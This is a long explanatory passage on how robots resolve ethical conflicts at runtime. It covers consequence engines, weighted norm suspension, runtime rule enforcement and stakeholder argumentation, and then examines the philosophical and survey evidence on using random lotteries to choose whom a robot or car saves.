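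Prediction works less well when the other party is also predicting. Robohub's *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* describes a later test in which a consequence engine cut the average of a measure called the danger ratio from about 20% to zero, though the robot took slightly longer and travelled slightly farther. The other robots in most of these experiments had no such engine. In Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment*, two robots that both had one sometimes sidestepped into each other's path as they approached, like two people trying to pass on a pavement. A person who sees a care robot coming will also adjust to it, so a robot that assumes people will carry on as they are may be wrong because its own movement changes what they do.

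### Checking the engine

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* describes how Dennis, Fisher and Winfield later rebuilt the engine so that a model checker could examine it. They replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

The researchers proved that if the robot detects a person in danger and has a safe path to them, that person does not fall. They could not prove that nobody ever falls, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. The first person never fell in, but the second had about a 72% probability of falling in.

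This difference arose because a detail of the route planner, rather than anything about the two people, in effect determined whom the robot would save. The robot always moved first to the same far corner, because that was the closest it could safely get to its goal. From there, the hole blocked its way to the second person whenever both were in danger. The results would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally distant squares.

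They also tested the engine apart from any particular environment. They gave it four abstract actions and had the model checker assign every combination of four outcomes to each, a total of 65,536 cases. The engine chose an action that put a human in the hole only if every other action did so too. The engine therefore follows its priorities, but people have to set them, and this version can express only simple ones. It cannot treat an outcome as worse in one context than in another. It also cannot let the robot move slightly too close to someone to avoid its own destruction, because any difference in human safety comes first.

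The engine also simulates only one action at a time, so it may choose a harmless move that leaves it with no acceptable next action. The car in the tunnel lost its fail-safe this way when it entered the bend too fast. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues develop the approach further in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, where they put the ethical reasoning in a separate layer that moderates the robot's actions.

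### Suspending a norm for as short a time as possible

A robot can look further ahead if it plans with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. From this model, the robot computes a policy, which gives an action for every state it may reach. Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz use such a model in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, the source of the simulated vacuum cleaner with the dangerous mess.

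They write the robot's norms in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The cleaner has four norms, each with a weight:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Always keep every room clean | 1 |
| Never talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Never suffer damage | 200 |
| Never injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

An earlier method looks for the policy most likely to obey every norm forever, which is sensible as long as some policy has a chance of succeeding. But the person in the simulation has a 20% chance of making a mess at each step, and the robot must sometimes stop cleaning to recharge, so every policy has zero probability of always keeping every room clean.

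The probability of obeying all four norms cannot be higher than the probability of obeying any one of them, so it is also zero. A robot that cleans diligently and protects people scores zero, and so does one that sits in its dock while someone steps on broken glass. Because zero is the maximum possible score, both count as optimal. The impossible cleaning norm therefore leaves the robot with no guidance about injuries it could still prevent.

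Kasenberg and Scheutz solve this by letting the robot suspend norms. At each step, besides its ordinary action, it chooses whether to keep or suspend each norm. When it suspends one, it skips that step in judging whether it has obeyed the norm, and pays a cost equal to the norm's weight. Costs count for 1% less with each step into the future, so the total is:

total cost = sum over steps t of 0.99^t × (weights of the norms suspended at step t)

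The robot looks for the policy with the lowest expected total. It therefore tends to suspend the least important norms for the shortest time. On an ordinary day, it suspends the cleaning norm while it recharges, because a flat battery would force it to suspend that norm forever.

Suppose the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. The penalty is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.9701 for waiting and 200 for vacuuming up the water. The robot waits, and cleans the other room in the meantime if there is a mess there.

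Next, the robot finds broken glass, which will damage it and will injure the person if they walk in. The person has a 12.5% chance of changing rooms at each step. The penalty for ignoring the glass for even one step is at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, while the penalty for vacuuming it up is 200, so the robot vacuums it up.

Finally, suppose the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone. Reaching them takes one step, and there is an 80% chance that they will still be talking by then. The expected cost of interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Once the person knows about the glass, the robot can leave it there permanently, which costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The total is 103.96, less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

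Most people would agree with the interruption, but the decision to leave the glass there for ever is odder. It depends on the discount rate, a technical setting that keeps the total penalty finite. If penalties shrank by 0.5% a step instead of 1%, the penalty for permanent neglect would be 200 and the total for warning would be about 204, so the robot would vacuum up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less. A family that approved the four weights might also not approve of all their consequences. A 0.5% chance of injuring someone carries a penalty of 40,000 × 0.005 = 200, the same as one step of damage to the robot, so the robot would accept any smaller chance of injury to avoid that damage.

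Unlike the consequence engine, this method evaluates whole sequences of actions, so it penalizes going back and forth between two rooms. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of norms. With four norms, each ordinary action has 16 versions, one for each combination of norms to keep or suspend. With 26, about the average in the nine SLEEC case studies, each would have over 67 million. The method also assumes that the robot has the correct value of every probability and can observe the state of the world exactly, which is rarely true outside a simulation.

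### Applying written rules while the robot runs

Checking a list of written rules is much faster than planning. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* presents SLEEC@run.time, software that applies SLEEC rules while a robot works. It wraps around the robot's existing software and repeats four steps:

1. Monitor: it turns sensor readings into the conditions that the rules use. For example, 26°C or more counts as "too warm".
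2. Analyse: it checks which rules those conditions trigger.
3. Plan: it works out the resulting obligations.
4. Execute: it turns the obligations into tasks, which override what the robot had planned.

The researchers wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that coaches diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre. Three of the rules deal with a patient who wants privacy in a hot room. The robot normally closes the door before a training session, but if the room is too warm, it asks whether it may leave the door open. If the patient agrees, the session starts. Otherwise, the robot closes the door and calls a nurse instead of starting the session. Cancelling one session is a good ethical fail-safe here because it neither exposes the patient nor makes them exercise in the heat.

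In 750 randomly generated situations, the system produced the right obligations every time. It added a delay of 76.1 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. Evaluating the rules took under 2 milliseconds of that, and passing messages and preparing data took most of the rest. With larger artificial rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses would roughly quadruple it. That should be manageable for a robot with a few dozen rules.

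The 750 tests show that the software follows its rules, but they don't show whether the rules are good. Four academic experts reviewed the rules and suggested some changes, but the researchers didn't consult patients. The prototype on the humanoid robot also doesn't implement time limits yet, which is a significant omission because time limits caused the conflict between the fire and fall rules for the home robot ALMI.

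SLEEC@run.time lets a robot quickly apply decisions that people made earlier to current facts, but it doesn't weigh one rule against another when they clash. The researchers rely on finding clashes before deployment. They write down combinations that must never occur, such as obligations to open and close the same door at once, and test the rules against them. If a clash gets past these checks, the system has no ranking for choosing between the two obligations.

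### Departing from an order

A robot may also have to choose between its instructions and another obligation that comes up while it is following them. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares five designs for a simulated rescue vehicle whose user has told it to save a particular person.

In one of their examples, the user assigns the vehicle to rescue John, and it comes near another victim, Sheila. If it stops for Sheila, it will reach John too late. The "utilitarian" design goes to Sheila, because picking someone up raises its score. The "dutiful" design first checks whether it could still save John after stopping for Sheila. It could not, so it rescues John and then picks up a third victim, Max.

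The researchers ran each design on the same 1,000 random maps. Each map was a grid of 20 by 20 squares with five victims and five hazardous areas. Every victim had a deadline of 45 time units, and the vehicle could carry two people. Entering a hazardous square broke a norm. In one version of the experiment it also cost five extra time units, and in the other it cost no extra time. These are the results for the version without the extra cost:

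| Design | Seeks other victims | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned victim saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful design also saved more people overall than the utilitarian-deontic one, averaging 1.54 per map compared with 1.36. This fits Winfield's experiment, in which a robot that kept changing course often saved nobody. But the whole gain came from assigned victims. Among the other victims, the dutiful design saved about 0.73 per map and the utilitarian-deontic one about 0.85, so some of them died because the dutiful design protected the assigned rescue.

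The results are weak evidence against utilitarian ethics because the utilitarian robot only compares its current score with its score just after picking up the new victim, who adds 50 points. The comparison leaves out the assigned victim's death if the detour later causes it. A utilitarian robot that predicted the whole mission might behave more like the dutiful one.

When driving through hazards took no extra time, the amoral vehicle saved the assigned victim on every map, while the deontic and dutiful vehicles, which never broke the hazard norm, failed on about 19% of maps. Keeping a vehicle out of danger seems less important than saving a person's life, but the dutiful design doesn't weigh the two. When hazards did take extra time, the amoral vehicle saved the assigned victim on only 72.6% of maps, compared with 81.2% for the dutiful one, because driving through hazards made it late.

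Muñoz-Avila and colleagues say that their rules for changing course are specific to rescue, and that other robots would need their own. A designer would also have to decide how strong a commitment should be. The dutiful vehicle will not take a detour that would let its assigned victim die, even to save several other people.

### An argument among stakeholders

These designs assume that someone has already chosen the norms and their order. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) proposes a moral advisor, Jiminy, for cases where the robot's stakeholders disagree. Jiminy stores each party's norms and builds arguments from them, so it can consider everyone's position without contacting anyone.

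In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. The law supports calling the police. Under the family's norms, the parents should handle it, and the manufacturer's norms protect its customers' privacy. The teenager might argue that the drug is medicinal, but an observation that the smoking is recreational defeats that argument. This leaves two sets of arguments, one for calling the police and one against. Each set is consistent and contains a counterargument to every attack on it.

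Jiminy chooses between them using a ranking of the values behind each set, with legality at the top and health at the bottom. One way to compare the sets is to check whether each value in one has a match in the other that is at least as important. The case for calling the police wins this test because the other set has no value as important as legality. Another way is to check whether one set contains a value that ranks no higher than anything in the other. Both sets include health, the lowest value, so they tie. Even after everyone has agreed on the ranking, the result therefore depends on which test is used, a technical choice that few families would know about.

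*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a three-step strategy for Jiminy. It first checks whether the arguments already settle the matter. If they don't, it combines the parties' norms in case their joint knowledge does. If that also fails, it applies rules about which party takes precedence in that context. This order is sensible because some disagreements disappear once the parties' facts are combined. However, the last step works only if someone has already written the rules of precedence.

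### Conflicts nobody foresaw

*Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2025) examines what a robot would need to know to handle a conflict that its designers never considered. It outlines five steps in which the robot recognises that the conflict is new, identifies its type, looks for relevant information, chooses among possible responses, and monitors whether the choice works. It uses simulated cases of an uncrewed ship to find out what knowledge these steps require.

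In one case, the ship has urgent orders to return to port when it learns that a sailor has fallen overboard somewhere behind it. It has enough fuel to go back about 10 nautical miles and still get home. A policy that trades off the chance of a rescue against the chance of getting home performs quite well over 1,000 simulations. But it sometimes makes the ship turn for home after spotting the sailor, which most people would find appalling. An alternative policy gives up the search when fuel runs low, but always completes the rescue once the ship has spotted the sailor. It does almost as well on both measures. The ship's policy therefore has to reflect that spotting someone changes the ship's duty to them, which a single weight for rescues can't do.

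In another case, pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and the uncrewed ship can reach only one in time. Its duty to stop attacks applies to all four, so ranking its duties cannot determine which ship to help. Jones and colleagues compare three strategies: going to the closest attack, protecting the ship with the highest potential ransom, and going wherever intervention would reduce the expected ransom most. The last strategy does best, which is hardly surprising because success is also measured by ransom. A measure based on the danger to crews might favour a different ship.

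New information can also change the best choice. Suppose the ship's command reports in a memo that more merchant ships now carry water cannons and can defend themselves. If the uncrewed ship ignores the memo, it may protect a vessel that doesn't need help and leave a defenceless one to the pirates. It should probably give less weight to the same claim in an anonymous social media post, so it also needs some way to judge its sources.

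In the most promising case, an uncrewed ship finds an unidentified object drifting near a shipping lane while pirates attack a merchant ship. It ought to inspect the object, which it may never find again, but it also has to stop the attack. It carries a small aerial drone, normally used to track lifeboats. If it sends the drone to mark the object with a beacon, it can deal with the pirates now and inspect the object later, without having to decide which duty matters more. A care robot facing two fallen residents might similarly help one and unlock the front door so that a neighbour can help the other.

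Jones and colleagues derive seven kinds of knowledge that a robot needs from these cases. The robot must know the norms, preferences that depend on circumstances, unusual uses for its equipment, and the current situation. It must also judge how reliable its information is, what kind of conflict it faces, and whether a fact or strategy would help it choose. None of the ten earlier approaches they reviewed covers all seven.

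This work analyzes what a robot would need but does not provide a working system. The simulations assume that the ship already has the relevant knowledge, and the researchers did not ask people what they would want the ship to do. The researchers also note that a ship under pressure may not have time to gather and weigh so much information.

### Limits of time and prediction

Resolving conflicts at runtime has a clear advantage when the right action depends on facts that change quickly. The vacuum cleaner used the same four weights to decide to wait for the puddle, remove the glass and interrupt the phone call. A designer could have written a rule for each of those responses, but would then have needed more rules for a slower puddle, a person already at the door, or a phone call in the next room.

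The time a robot has to settle a conflict depends heavily on its job. If it didn't brake, the car in the tunnel would complete only two half-second cycles of Winfield's engine before it hit the crashed van. Faster computers would help, but the car would also need to spot the problem before its options ran out. A care robot whose patient has refused insulin can wait twenty minutes, which is long enough for thousands of simulations.

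Prediction errors matter most when two options are nearly equal. In the broken glass case, the robot estimated a 12.5% chance that the person would walk in. Vacuuming would have been the better option at any chance above about 0.5%, so even a large error would not have changed the robot's choice. But the robot can't always tell whether it is close to such a threshold, particularly if it has left out a possible outcome.

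People are also much harder to predict than an e-puck rolling towards a hole. A simulator can estimate where a patient will be in two seconds, but it may predict poorly whether a frightened patient will accept an injection if the robot asks again more gently. The robot also needs to look far enough ahead. A missed dose of insulin causes harm over hours, so an engine that looked only ten seconds ahead would rate waiting as safe, however long the patient had already gone without it. It would never detect a conflict, so it would leave the patient untreated without weighing the options.

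Runtime methods also miss outcomes that nobody gave a score. Winfield's engine scores collisions and falls, so it would give knocking on a bathroom door the same score as walking in. People can overlook such outcomes when they write rules too, but they can read the rules before anyone uses the robot. With a runtime method, they have to infer what the robot will do from its scores and simulator, which is harder. Recording each prediction and score would help investigators afterwards, but it wouldn't prevent the original mistake.

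### When there is still no answer

Some conflicts can't be settled by any of these methods. Suppose a competent patient keeps refusing insulin until waiting is no longer safe, and the people who wrote the robot's norms never agreed on whether health or autonomy comes first. SLEEC@run.time has no rule to apply. Without a ranking of values, Jiminy has one defensible set of arguments for injecting and another for holding back. The consequence engine and the vacuum cleaner's planner would produce an answer if someone assigned a number to overriding a refusal, but doing so would only hide the disagreement. More simulation won't help, because the robot may already have predicted both outcomes correctly.

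In other cases everyone agrees on the values, but neither option is better by those values. Suppose two residents fall at the same moment in rooms equally far from the robot, and seem equally hurt. The consequence engine gives the same total danger whichever room the robot goes to, and the planner finds the same cost. A robot with the dutiful design has two commitments and can keep only one. A SLEEC rule about falls applies to both residents, and ranking duties doesn't help any more than it did with the pirates. The robot could look for a new fact or another way to help, but neither resident gets help while it looks. If its designers haven't given it a fallback, it may set off for one room, turn back for the other, and reach both too late.

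## Choosing at random

A robot with no reason to prefer one fallen resident over the other could choose between them at random. A computer can draw a random number in far less than a millisecond, and neither resident could complain of favouritism. But philosophers and engineers have also proposed random choice when the options are far from equal, such as saving five people or one. Those proposals need a stronger defence, because a random choice will sometimes let more people die.

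### Three ways to use chance

The most modest proposal uses chance only to break ties:

1. Score every available action.
2. List the actions whose scores fall within a small margin of the best.
3. If the list has more than one entry, draw one, giving each the same chance.

The robot needs the margin because two scores calculated to several decimal places will rarely match exactly. Choosing at random never lowers the score of the chosen action by more than the margin, so a designer can limit the loss by keeping the margin small.

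A robot that doesn't choose at random still breaks ties, usually by taking the first action in a list. In the grid world that Dennis, Fisher and Winfield checked, the second person was much more likely to fall than the first because the route planner tended to head for one corner. A care robot that goes through rooms in numerical order would always help the resident of room 1 before the resident of room 7, who could reasonably object.

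A broader proposal for cars comes from Rafiee, in *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, published in 2025. Rafiee calls it an objective decision system:

1. List the possible outcomes of the crash.
2. Remove those that are discriminatory or that no legal or moral principle could justify.
3. Draw one of the rest, giving each the same chance.

This filtered draw ignores how good the remaining outcomes are, so one that barely passes has the same chance as the best. The odds also depend on what counts as an option. Winfield's robot considered about 30 moves at a time. If 20 of them led to one resident and 10 to the other, a draw among moves would give the first resident a two-in-three chance of getting help. A designer should therefore group the moves by who gets help and draw among the groups.

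Rafiee's filter is looser than the test for an ethical fail-safe. If two actions both pass that test, either is tolerable, and choosing between them at random does no harm. But the filter also allows outcomes in which somebody dies, as long as the law or a moral theory would excuse them.

A weighted lottery gives people different chances according to their claims:

1. Give each person tickets in proportion to the strength of their claim to be saved.
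2. Draw one ticket.
3. Save its holder, along with anyone else the same action saves.

If everyone's claim is equally strong, each person gets one ticket, and a group's chance of rescue is proportional to its size. The philosopher Jens Timmermann defended this version, which he called the "individualist lottery", in 2004.

### Five people against one

Suppose smoke is filling a care home and has trapped five residents in the day room and one in a bedroom. A robot has time to open only one door, and everyone behind the other will die.

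A robot that counts every death equally and uses chance only to break ties will always open the day room, because that leads to one death instead of five. A filtered draw gives each rescue an equal chance if both pass the filter. In a lottery with one ticket per person, the robot has a five in six chance of opening the day room.

| Rule | Chance for each of the five | Chance for the one | Expected deaths |
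|---|---|---|---|
| Always save the five | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| One ticket each | 83% | 17% | 1.67 |

Expected deaths are the average over many such fires. With the coin, half the fires kill one person and half kill five, so the average is (1 + 5) / 2 = 3. With tickets, five-sixths of the fires kill one person and one-sixth kill five, so the average is 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 5 = 10/6, or about 1.67. Over 300 fires, about 300 people would die if the robot always saved the five, 900 if it used the coin and 500 if it used the tickets.

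The coin's two extra deaths buy equal chances for all six people. The tickets cost two-thirds of a death more than always saving the five, and give the person in the bedroom a small chance instead of none. Both rules buy that person's chance at the same price. If the robot opens the bedroom with probability p, expected deaths are:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 5 = 1 + 4p

Each extra ten percentage points for the person in the bedroom therefore costs 0.4 of a death.

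The two rules differ much more in larger emergencies. With fifty people in the day room, the coin gives 25.5 expected deaths and the tickets give 1.96. For groups of m and n people, where m is larger, the tickets give 2mn / (m + n) expected deaths, which is always less than twice the minimum possible, n. A designer who wants everyone to have some chance can therefore use tickets to keep expected deaths within that limit, whereas the coin has no such limit.

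The most serious objection to any lottery between unequal groups is that these deaths are avoidable. The objection is even stronger when people adopt the rule beforehand. If each of the six residents is equally likely to be the one in the bedroom, each has an 83% chance of surviving under "always save the five", 72% with the tickets and 50% with the coin, so all six would do best to vote for saving the five.

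That vote assumes that nobody knows where they will be. A resident who never leaves their bedroom can expect to be in the smaller group in every fire, just as a motorcyclist can expect to be outnumbered by the people on a bus. If the rule is "save the greater number", the robot will always choose the other group over them. This is a reason to protect such people better in other ways, such as with a second robot or a fire door, before accepting more deaths.

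### Should the numbers count?

The best-known case for the coin comes from Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?* Six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and each of the others needs only a fifth of it. Most people think its owner should save the five. Taurek disagrees, starting from what David could do if the drug were his:

1. If David owned the drug, he could permissibly use it to save himself.
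2. If David may choose the outcome that is best for David, so may anyone else who has no special obligation to the others.
3. So someone else who owned the drug could permissibly give it to David, and has no duty to save the five.

The second premise has odd consequences. Most of us think that a man may keep his own arm rather than give it up to save a stranger's life. By the same reasoning, a bystander may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die, and Taurek accepts this. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, begins a reply with this case and asks how the bystander could differ from the man whose arm is at stake. An obvious difference is that the man would lose his arm, while the bystander would lose nothing. People may refuse to make a great sacrifice, but it doesn't follow that others may refuse it on their behalf.

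The argument is even weaker for a robot. Taurek imagines someone who saves David out of friendship, and he sets aside special obligations such as a contract or a doctor's duty to regular patients. A care robot has no friends among the residents, and its operator has probably signed a contract with all six.

Taurek's argument for the coin itself doesn't depend on friendship:

1. A death matters to the rescuer because of what it means to the person who dies.
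2. Nobody's death is a greater loss to them because other people die too.
3. So when five people die, nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's would be.
4. A rescuer who is equally concerned for all six people should give each an equal chance.

Taurek says he would toss the coin even if fifty people were on one side, but he doesn't claim that everyone else must.

The first three steps are fairly persuasive. To adapt one of Taurek's comparisons, five people's headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone. But the fourth step doesn't follow from them. Opening the day room prevents five terrible losses, each to a different person, and a rescuer can care about all five people without adding their losses into a single larger one. Equal concern is also compatible with giving everyone a ticket. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have made a related argument. If the robot tosses a coin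 between two people and then finds a third person behind one of the doors, tossing the same coin would treat the third person as if they weren't there.

Rob Lawlor takes a middle position in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*. Lawlor concedes that tossing a coin has some moral value, and that it may be the right choice when two groups are close enough in size, but denies that it always is. If one room held 100 people and the other 101, tossing a coin would give everyone an equal chance and lead to an average of half a death more than saving the larger group. With five people against one, it would lead to an average of two more deaths. Lawlor's position seems the most sensible use of Taurek's idea, though someone has to decide how close in size the groups must be.

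### Fairness and its limits

John Broome agrees with Taurek that the coin is fair, but not that the robot should toss it. His argument separates fairness from the good that an action does:

1. Fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength.
2. The six people have equal claims, but the robot cannot save them all.
3. An equal chance of being saved is a partial substitute for being saved, so tossing a coin is the fair procedure.
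4. Saving five people instead of one does so much more good that it outweighs the unfairness.
5. So the robot should open the day room without tossing a coin.

In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) accepts only the coin toss as a fair way to choose between five people and one, and rejects three other procedures that Kamm had considered fair. This can be confusing because Broome is also the main defender of weighted lotteries. The weights in his theory reflect the strength of each person's claim, which does not increase with the size of their group.

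Fairness alone is also a poor guide for a rescuer. In *Treating Broome Fairly*, Christian Piller quotes Broome's view that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount of a good, even none. By that standard, Winfield's dithering robot was perfectly fair to both stand-in humans in the 14 runs in which it saved neither. A robot needs some reason other than fairness to save anyone, and that reason is presumably stronger when it can save more people.

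If one resident's claim is three times as strong as another's, a weighted lottery would give the first a 75% chance of help and the second 25%. Critics object that nobody could calculate such weights. A defender can answer that rough weights are still fairer than ignoring the weaker claim. The harder problem is that the weaker claim will sometimes win. If one resident is bleeding badly and another has a bruised hip, few people would want the robot to help the second one time in four. Weighting makes more sense when both claims are serious and people disagree about which is stronger.

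Some philosophers doubt that anyone is obliged to hold a lottery even when two claims are exactly equal, and think a rescuer may simply pick. That seems right for a passer-by who will face such a choice once in a lifetime. But a robot that picks will pick the same way every time, and so will every other robot running its software, so whoever comes second in the software's list will always be at a disadvantage.

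Tobey Scharding's *Recognize Everyone’s Interests* (2020), published in *Business Ethics Quarterly*, applies similar ideas to crashes in which an autonomous vehicle cannot avoid killing someone. Scharding compares four algorithms: killing fewer people, protecting passengers, showing equal concern for everyone's survival, and recognising everyone's interests. The argument for the last runs roughly as follows:

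1. Killing a smaller group to avoid killing a larger one, on the basis of numbers alone, disrespects the humanity of the people in the smaller group.
2. It is unethical to disrespect people's humanity in this way.
3. So a car should not choose its victims by numbers alone.
4. An algorithm that recognises everyone's interests will probably kill fewer people, but for a different reason.

A lottery that gives each person one ticket would fit that description, since it usually saves the larger group without ever adding people up. It is debatable whether this respects the smaller group. The person in the bedroom gets only a one-in-six chance of surviving, though without being counted as outnumbered. Someone who finds that chance worthless will see little difference between this algorithm and one that always kills fewer people.

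Scharding's cases also involve killing, whereas Taurek's involve failing to rescue. A care robot that opens one door during a fire fails to rescue the people behind the others, but it didn't start the fire. A car that uses a lottery to choose between staying on course and mounting the pavement may kill a pedestrian who was in no danger before the draw. That pedestrian can fairly ask why they were included in the lottery.

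### Random choice by cars

In a 2014 *Wired* article, the philosopher Patrick Lin considered having cars use a random number generator to choose whom to hit. One attraction is that a car choosing this way between a motorcyclist with a helmet and one without wouldn't penalise either for what they wore. It would also resemble a human driver, who reacts unpredictably in an emergency and has little time to reason.

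Lin gave three reasons why choosing at random may not be good enough. People want driverless cars because the cars should make better decisions than human drivers, so resembling a driver's panic is a weak argument for a random choice. Programmers also can't say, as a driver can, that they had no time to think. And people who make hard ethical choices should be able to show how they reasoned, which a random choice lets them avoid.

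On the last objection, Lin is right if the programmers left a conflict to chance because that was easier than thinking about it. But if they examined the options, found no reason to prefer one and can explain this, they have shown their reasoning, and the draw only implements it.

Rafiee, following the legal scholar Neil Duxbury, suggests that a lottery has an advantage because it has no human element and so can lift accountability for hard choices from particular people. Knowing that nobody chose the victim may well comfort an engineer, but whoever chose to use a lottery is still responsible for that choice. A company that programs a coin toss between saving five people and saving one has accepted two more deaths on average than if it always saved the five, and it should answer for them just as it would if it had programmed a ranking.

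Rafiee's other arguments are more convincing. A random draw leaves no room for prejudice about the people involved. It is also harder to exploit. If pedestrians know that a car will always swerve for them, they may become careless, and criminals could use the same knowledge to stop the car. A car that might not swerve deters criminals, but it also endangers a child who stumbles into the road.

A fixed rule may be simpler than choosing at random. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, recommends that a car "brake and evade" when its rules conflict, fail to cover the situation, or leave the right action uncertain. Other road users can anticipate this, and it usually makes the crash less severe whoever is involved, but it doesn't help a robot choosing between two doors.

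Goodall also stresses that after a crash, investigators must be able to understand why the car acted as it did, or they cannot prevent it from happening again. A random choice can meet part of this demand, because the company can explain which options were open, why it treated them as equal and how the draw came out. It cannot explain why one person died and not the other, because there was no reason. If the options really were equal, saying so is better than inventing a reason. But if five people died because of a coin toss, their families would ask why the robot tossed a coin at all.

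### What people think of it

Surveys about driverless cars have usually made people choose between victims. *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) added the option of a random draw in three studies with 935 participants in Germany and the United States.

In the first study, German students earned an average of €8.70 for a tedious task. A decider then had to cancel one person's earnings, cancel two other people's, or let a computer pick one of these two options with equal chances. The choice was hypothetical for 52 deciders and real for 50. In the second study, 72 other students divided 100 points among the three choices according to how moral they judged each to be. In the third, Americans online considered two hypothetical cases. In one, a car must kill either one pedestrian or two. In the other, a hospital algorithm must assign the only available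 specialist to one of two patients, a 50-year-old with a 75% chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85% chance.

| Case | Favoured harming one rather than two | Favoured the random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Lost earnings, hypothetical | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Lost earnings, real | 48% | 46% |
| Moral ratings | 45.8% | 50% |
| Car and pedestrians | 67.6% | 30.6% |
| Two patients | No such option | 51.1% |

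For the moral ratings, the table shows the share of raters who gave each choice the most points. The average scores were nearly the same, at 45.1 points for the draw and 43.6 for harming one person.

The deciders knew they would learn the result of any draw, so they couldn't use it to avoid finding out whom they had harmed. Bodenschatz and colleagues also take the moral ratings as evidence that people chose the draw on principle and weren't just avoiding a decision. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the raters and the deciders were different people. The difference between real and hypothetical choices is also uncertain, because groups of about 50 are too small to distinguish 46% from 35% reliably.

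Participants chose a random draw most often in the case of the two patients, where one had more years ahead and the other a better chance of surviving. This case is the closest to a conflict with no common measure for comparing the options. They chose the draw least often in the car case, where one option clearly killed fewer people, but almost a third still chose it, which is more than a designer might expect.

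But none of these cases shows what people think when the choice is between five people and one. When the choice is between one victim and two, flipping a coin instead of saving the larger group leads to half an extra death on average, compared with two in the care home fire. Bodenschatz and colleagues expect that a bigger difference in numbers would make saving the larger group more attractive. The participants were also not at risk themselves. The researchers mention one real lottery, which hospitals in Pennsylvania used in 2020 to allocate remdesivir, a scarce drug for Covid-19. Patients who lost reportedly still supported it, though the evidence is anecdotal.

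Rafiee asked Australian adults about six crashes, explained the legal position in each, and offered the filtered draw alongside the fixed outcomes. The draw was the most popular answer in five of the six. In the other, the car could swerve into a motorcyclist in full protective gear, who would be severely injured but survive. Most participants preferred this outcome to any in which someone died. People who like lotteries seem to want one only when the options are about equally bad.

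The paper gives neither the number of participants nor the percentages, so it is hard to know how reliable these results are. Some participants may also have misunderstood the draw. In one crash scenario, a car with failed brakes could go off a cliff with its passenger or swerve into a bystander, and the survey stated that the law forbids sacrificing the bystander. The draw still ranked first, even though a filter that removed unjustified outcomes would have left only the cliff, with nothing to draw between.

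Chance plays a much smaller part in Rafiee's final policy than in the survey. A car first chooses injury over death, then tries to confine harm to whoever caused the danger, and then avoids actively killing. It draws only if these principles fail or it lacks the time or technology to apply them. Rafiee applies the policy to the same six crashes, and none of them requires a draw. A car without time to apply the principles may also lack the time to work out which outcomes are justified, so the filtered draw is a doubtful backup when time is short.

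### Drawing once and keeping a record

A robot that chooses at random must keep to its choice. If Winfield's robot had tossed a coin in each of ten cycles, the chance of getting the same result every time would have been 1 in 512. In nearly every run, it would have gone back and forth between the two people, which is the dithering that random choice was meant to stop.

The robot should therefore store the result and treat the decision as made. It should reconsider only after a substantial change, such as a jammed door, a neighbour reaching one of the residents, or the discovery that one of them is much more badly hurt.

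Robots that work together need to share one random draw. If two robots each toss their own coin to decide which of two fallen residents to help, both will go to the same resident half the time. Separate draws are useful when robots are blocking each other, like the two in Winfield's laboratory that kept sidestepping into each other's path. If each robot picks a side at random, they have an even chance of getting past on each attempt and a 1-in-32 chance of still being stuck after five.

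A record of the draw helps people trust it. Bodenschatz and colleagues point out that a person who tosses a coin in private cannot prove that they accepted the first result, and they cite experiments in which people manipulated coin tosses in their own favour. A machine's draw is easier to verify because outsiders can inspect its code, and the machine can write each draw to a distributed ledger, a record held in many places that nobody can alter unnoticed. The log should contain the options, why the robot treated them as eligible, the chance it gave each, the number it drew and the resulting action. The robot should write the log before acting, so that nobody can repeat the draw until they get the result they want.

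A robot could also pick a random number between 0 and 1 at the start of each day and file a sealed copy with a regulator. In an emergency it would use that number, and investigators could later check that it had. The designers would also have to fix the order of the options in advance. Otherwise, if a number below 0.5 selects the first option, someone who knows the number could choose the victim by rearranging the list.

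A robot that chooses at random is harder to test than one that always does the same thing in the same situation. A car that brakes correctly in one test may swerve in the next, so a single pass proves little. Engineers can avoid most of this problem by testing the parts separately. They can force the draw to come out each way and check what the robot does, then run the random number generator by itself. About 200 draws give a good chance of noticing that a supposedly fair coin comes up heads 60% of the time. Noticing 51% takes about 20,000 draws, which a computer can make in moments.

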